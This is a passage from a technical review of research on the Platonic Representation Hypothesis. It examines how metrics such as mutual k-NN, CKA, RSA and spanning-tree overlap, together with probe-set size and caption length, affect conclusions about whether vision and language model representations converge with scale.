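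Gröger and colleagues argue that, even among nearby inputs, models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how near they are. To test this, they used CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which turns a distance *r* into a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²). When σ is small, only very close pairs count. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a raw score near 1 suggests that both kernels were almost empty off the diagonal, in which case there were few close pairs whose distances could have agreed. At larger σ, the models agreed significantly, but their agreement did not clearly rise with model scale.

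Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the PRH rather than refuting it, since the PRH implies it. This is a fair description of the data, but the PRH's theoretical argument predicts specific similarities between inputs. Shared neighbours are compatible with that prediction and with many others, so the refined hypothesis gives up much of what made the original distinctive. Gröger and colleagues also limit their negative finding about global convergence to the models and data they tested.

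### Neighbours, distances and scale

Junwon You and three co-authors object to the local reading in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). Mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two ways at once. Mutual k-NN is local, and it records only which inputs are related. CKA is global, and it also depends on how strongly they are related. If one shows a trend and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason. The paper therefore separates them:

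| | Which inputs are related | Also how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual k-NN | Mutual k-NN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted in the same way |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with links of the smallest possible total length. For *n* inputs it has n−1 links, and the overlap is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the six-picture example from the first section, the image network's tree runs wolf–husky–cat–tiger–taxi–bus and the language network's runs husky–cat–wolf–tiger–taxi–bus. They share three of five links (husky–cat, tiger–taxi and taxi–bus), so the overlap is 0.6. Unlike a list of nearest neighbours, a tree must include a link between distant groups, such as tiger–taxi here.

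The weighted versions give a shared link full weight only if its length is the same in both models, after each model's distances are divided by their 90th percentile to put them on a common scale. A link with scaled lengths *a* and *b* has weight exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), so a smaller τ penalizes a given mismatch more. You and co-authors applied the shuffling correction to all four measures and compared 204 pairs of language and vision models, again using the 1,024 captioned images.

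On relations alone, models converged at both scales. All 204 pairs were significantly above chance, the overlap generally rose with model size, and the tree scores ranked the pairs almost exactly as mutual k-NN did (a rank correlation of 0.97). Requiring agreement on distance lowered both scores at about the same rate:

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score kept | Global score kept |
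|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as τ shrinks, so the decline alone proves little. A decline of about this size would be expected if the lengths of shared links differed by somewhat less than a fifth on average. Whether that is poor agreement depends on how much the lengths vary overall, and distances in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equal.

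The change in the trend is better evidence, because shrinking all scores by the same factor would not change the trend. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and local score was 0.91 for relations alone, 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.0001. For the tree, the correlations were 0.77, 0.39 and 0.13. Correlations with the size of the vision model were still about 0.7 at both scales when τ was 0.1. So agreement on distances increases somewhat with model size, but much less reliably than agreement on relations. The results were similar with cosine similarity in place of distance, with a different way of measuring distance along the data, and on 143 pairs of video and language models.

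The case for global convergence is less secure because much of a spanning tree is local. The tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Two models could therefore share many links just by agreeing on nearest neighbours, which would also explain why the tree scores follow mutual k-NN so closely. You and co-authors acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Measuring overlap separately for links that do not join nearest neighbours would show whether models also agree on how groups of neighbours connect.

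Rotations, which preserve all distances, worked in Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments. This suggests that distances may agree better than these results imply, at least among language models.

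## How the choice of probe data changes the result

The cross-modal PRH experiment used 1,024 captioned images. With so few inputs, two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbour only because the set contains nothing closer.

Suppose we add a yellow sports car and a black London cab to the six pictures in the first section. The image network, which places pictures by appearance, puts the sports car at 10.2, close to the yellow taxi at 10, and the black cab at 10.7. The language network puts the cab at 10.1 and the sports car at 10.6. The taxi's nearest neighbour used to be the bus in both networks, because the bus was the only other vehicle. Now it is the sports car in the image network and the black cab in the language network. With k = 1, the score over all the pictures drops from 0.33 to 0, although neither network has changed. With k = 3, each of the four vehicles still has the other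 three as its neighbours in both networks. Both networks group the vehicles together, but they differ in which vehicles they place closest to each other.

### From a thousand inputs to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues ran this test on real models in a paper they released in April 2026 and later revised, softening several claims. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries and looked for each query's neighbours in increasingly large probe sets, with up to a million captioned images from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a collection taken from the web. They first removed duplicate images and captions, which would have produced easy matches. The models were DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

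The nearest neighbours were much more relevant when the pool of captions was larger. One query was a photograph captioned "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (a Dutch island). Among 1,024 captions, the language model's nearest neighbours included a Swiss mountain and a street in Vienna. Among a million, they included a beach on the same island and several other lighthouses.

Agreement between the two models fell sharply. The chance levels below are k/(n−1).

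| Probe set | k | Mutual k-NN | Chance level | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

One objection is that a fixed *k* becomes a stricter test as the probe set grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. Any two models that are not identical will score lower on the larger set, so a falling score is expected.

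Koepke and colleagues accept that the test becomes finer, but as a control they ran it on pairs of models of the same modality, whose scores were much more stable. With k = 1, the score for two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and for two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which do not share a training recipe, agreed less, but their score was also fairly stable. None of these pairs lost more than half its score, although the published curves stop at a million inputs. Large probe sets therefore do not make the score collapse for every pair of models.

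This control is imperfect because two vision models see the same pixels and two language models read the same words, while a caption leaves out most of its image. Some of the difference between 0.35 and 0.001 must come from this missing information. To test how much, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia images. The new captions raised the scores, but scores still fell as the probe set grew. The same decline appeared when they used larger models, other model families, or layers chosen anew at each size. Results were similar for video and audio, with probe sets of up to 100,000 clips.

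The cross-modal score stayed stable as the probe set grew, with *k* kept at 1% of the set's size. The two models' broad neighbourhoods therefore keep overlapping to a similar degree as inputs are added.

Koepke and colleagues dismiss the comparison with chance because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They say the score at 15 million inputs is about 800 times chance, but by their own numbers it is 12,000 times chance. The figure of 800 is consistent with using the chance level for one million inputs.

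The corrected ratio makes the remaining agreement look less coarse. Two models that sorted the inputs into the same equal-sized categories, but chose neighbours at random within them, would need about 14 categories to score 0.135 on 1,024 inputs and about 12,000 to score 0.008 on 15 million. The figure of 12,000 may overstate the real agreement, because Koepke and colleagues found that most of the exact matches in the largest sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

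### How local is "local" agreement?

Gröger and colleagues' finding that neighbourhood agreement remains after calibration also comes mostly from comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Koepke and colleagues object that a neighbourhood covering 1% of the probe set is still coarse, so the finding applies to broad categories rather than fine detail.

With about a million inputs and k = 10, better language models no longer agreed more closely with DINOv2. The trend returned when k was raised to 1% of the probe set, or 10,240 neighbours. In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues suggested that the original trend might result from the sparse probe set. The revised version describes it as a property of coarse structure, which is a better reading of the same data. A fine-grained trend is also hard to rule out when scores are this low. At a score of 0.01,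 only about 100 of the 10,240 neighbours match, which leaves little room for differences between models.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration and the "global" agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap. This doesn't explain why one showed a trend with scale and the other did not. The distinction that You and co-authors drew between which inputs are related and how far apart they are offers an explanation at any level of coarseness.

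### Several captions for one image

The original experiment paired each image with one caption. In practice, many captions fit an image and many images fit a caption. Koepke and colleagues tested both cases, using a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. The mutual k-NN score (k = 10) fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. Scores also fell on real Wikipedia data with up to five images per caption or five captions per image.

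This drop is weak evidence about the models. With 12 images per prompt, each image has 11 others made from the same prompt, enough to fill all ten neighbour slots. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, so its ten neighbours must be other prompts. The two lists of neighbours then have almost nothing in common, even if both models place exactly the same prompts close together.

In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues left open whether the drop in mutual k-NN scores reflected the models or the metric. For the revision, they ran RSA and CKA on the same representations, and both scores stayed nearly flat. They now call the drop a limitation of the protocol. The drop is a good reason not to use ordinary mutual k-NN on such data, but it isn't evidence against convergence.

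### Longer captions and the remaining gap

Huh and colleagues left open how much the information missing from captions matters in practice. To vary caption length, they had a language model summarize one set of dense captions.

Koepke and colleagues tested a wider range of caption lengths, using Gemini to write captions of under 15 to over 1,000 words for images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Agreement rose with length, as Huh and colleagues had found, but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. On the original 1,024 Wikipedia images, longer captions raised calibrated RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and calibrated CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. The original Wikipedia captions gave lower scores than even the shortest new ones, and they are so terse that they also reduced agreement between language models. Gröger and colleagues used these original captions, so their calibrated scores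 probably underestimate what the models share.

Koepke and colleagues judged the height of the plateau against the agreement between two vision models on ImageNet. Image–text agreement reached 83–92% of that level in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. They explain the difference by reducing each representation to its largest principal components. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with the top three components on each side and 0.55 with all of them. The top three components carry 80% of the weight in CKA, so the rest barely affect it. The smaller components contain more than noise, because each model's own distances keep changing as they are added, and pairs of vision models still agree when they are included.

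Koepke and colleagues conclude that both modalities represent fine detail but arrange it differently. Two features of the data complicate this conclusion. First, the level of agreement between vision models comes partly from comparing closely related ones. Even the pair they call cross-family is DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Less closely related vision models might agree less, which would narrow the gap. Second, the plateau in agreement as captions get longer doesn't prove that the captions include all the relevant information. Longer captions may still omit details that a vision model uses, and averaging over hundreds of tokens may blur the details they include.

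Their results within ImageNet classes also fit poorly with the idea that models agree only coarsely. When they computed RSA separately within each class, so that a beagle was compared only with other beagles, image–text agreement reached 77–85% of the vision–vision level, a smaller gap than for RSA over all images. With 1,000 classes of 15 images each, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so the overall RSA score mostly measures whether models agree on distances between unrelated things, which Huh and colleagues thought might not matter.

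An experiment in the first version supports the same conclusion. Each query had 49 candidates of its own class in the probe set, with captions averaging 981 words. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46% of the time for DINOv2 and 58% for OpenLLaMA, but the two models chose the same item only about 11% of the time. Koepke and colleagues took this as evidence that the models organize classes differently, but 11% is well above chance. Two models that agreed on the class and then chose at random among its 49 images would pick the same one about 2% of the time, and less often if they sometimes chose the wrong class. Some of the 11% could be shared mistakes, such as matching a bookstore to a library, but the models still agreed on a particular image in those cases. With detailed captions, the models evidently share some structure finer than the class.

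### Newer language models

The PRH predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 newer ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. They fitted a straight line to the older models, predicting each model's mutual k-NN with DINOv2 from its benchmark score, and tested the line on the newer models. In the table, an R² of 1 means the line predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the newer models' average mutual k-NN, and a negative value means it does worse.

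| Benchmark | Older models, mutual k-NN | Newer models, mutual k-NN | Newer models, calibrated RSA | Newer models, calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
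| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |

The first version gave values between −8.6 and −3.7 for the last four benchmarks and concluded that the trend did not hold for newer models. The revised version makes the narrower claim that the trend levels off on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks and partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext.

HellaSwag and Wikitext are the closest of the six benchmarks to what language models learn in pretraining, and Huh and colleagues also plotted the ability to predict text in their main result. A model can get better at school mathematics by training on worked solutions, without representing photo captions any differently. A straight line also described GSM8K poorly from the start. The negative values for reasoning are therefore weaker evidence against the PRH than they look. However, the partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext is fragile. When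 Koepke and colleagues split a slightly larger selection of models into those with only pretraining and those with further training, R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks.

The test also kept the vision models fixed. Agreement levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, but the PRH is about vision and language models both improving, and nobody has yet repeated the test with newer vision models as well. No language model in the test exceeded 70 billion parameters.

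Among the older models, calibrated RSA scores followed language ability fairly closely, with an R² of 0.60 on HellaSwag and 0.69 on Wikitext. Calibrated CKA scores followed it less closely, with values of 0.21 and 0.32. Both metrics are global, so the global trend that Gröger and colleagues found to fade after calibration fades more under some global metrics than others.

### Near and distant sentences

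Comparing language models removes the problem of missing information, because both models read the same sentence. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral 7B, on 10,000 sentences from the web. Their version of RSA counts a pair of sentences only if one is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one model. Agreement was about 0.10 with *k* = 50 (0.5% of the sentences), 0.31 with *k* = 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs.

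The selection of pairs accounts for some of this difference. If a selected pair is far apart in one model, it must be close in the other, which pushes the correlation down. In a toy example by Wu and Khosla, where two models shared the same classes but the items within each class were shuffled, the score was −0.16 instead of zero. A second version of the score, which gives more weight to pairs that are close in both models, should be less affected by this and showed the same pattern. But nearby pairs also span a narrow range of distances, so small disagreements can change their order. Models probably agree less about the order of similar sentences, but the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 exaggerates the difference.

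This result and the finding that local agreement rises with scale while global agreement does not can both hold, because Wu and Khosla measured how much given pairs of models agree, not how agreement changes as models grow. For example, two small models could score 0.05 locally and 0.50 globally, and two large ones 0.15 and 0.50. Local agreement is lower than global agreement in both pairs, but only local agreement rises with scale. The measures also differ, since mutual k-NN ignores the order of distances that RSA depends on.

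Wu and Khosla also tested groups of sentences that shared either a meaning or a grammatical form. For each type, a language model wrote 150 groups of 50 variants, with each group based on one sentence. RSA averaged 0.48 across the original sentences, which covered varied subjects, 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning in different words, and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. So whether a narrow probe set lowers agreement depends on what its sentences share.

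Language models' representations were similar even for lists of invented words, with an RSA of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for sentences in which one real word had been replaced. Such lists describe nothing, so part of the similarity between language models must come from something other than a shared representation of the world, perhaps spelling or length.

### From one image dataset to another

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether models with similar representations on one set of images also have similar representations on another. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the results between datasets. The average correlation was 0.76, so pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on others, but there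 are many exceptions, especially on medical images and photographs of aircraft.

The training objective mattered more than architecture or size. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best from one dataset to another. Similarities between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with text carried over worst. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, which may be missing from another dataset.

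They also tested whether strong models have similar representations. On datasets covering a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. They conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH) holds depends on the dataset. They used CKA without calibration, so width may have affected individual scores, but RSA and a more local form of CKA gave similar results.

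Later work only partly agrees about which models are consistent. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) grouped vision models by similarity on ImageNet and three other image datasets. Supervised models fell into the same groups each time, while the groups of self-supervised models changed. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that, on a fixed dataset, the choice of metric had little effect on the estimated similarity of image classifiers trained to be robust. Varying the data can show that a conclusion depends on the data. Calling the conclusion wrong requires knowing the right answer, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, and nobody knows the right answer for natural images and captions.
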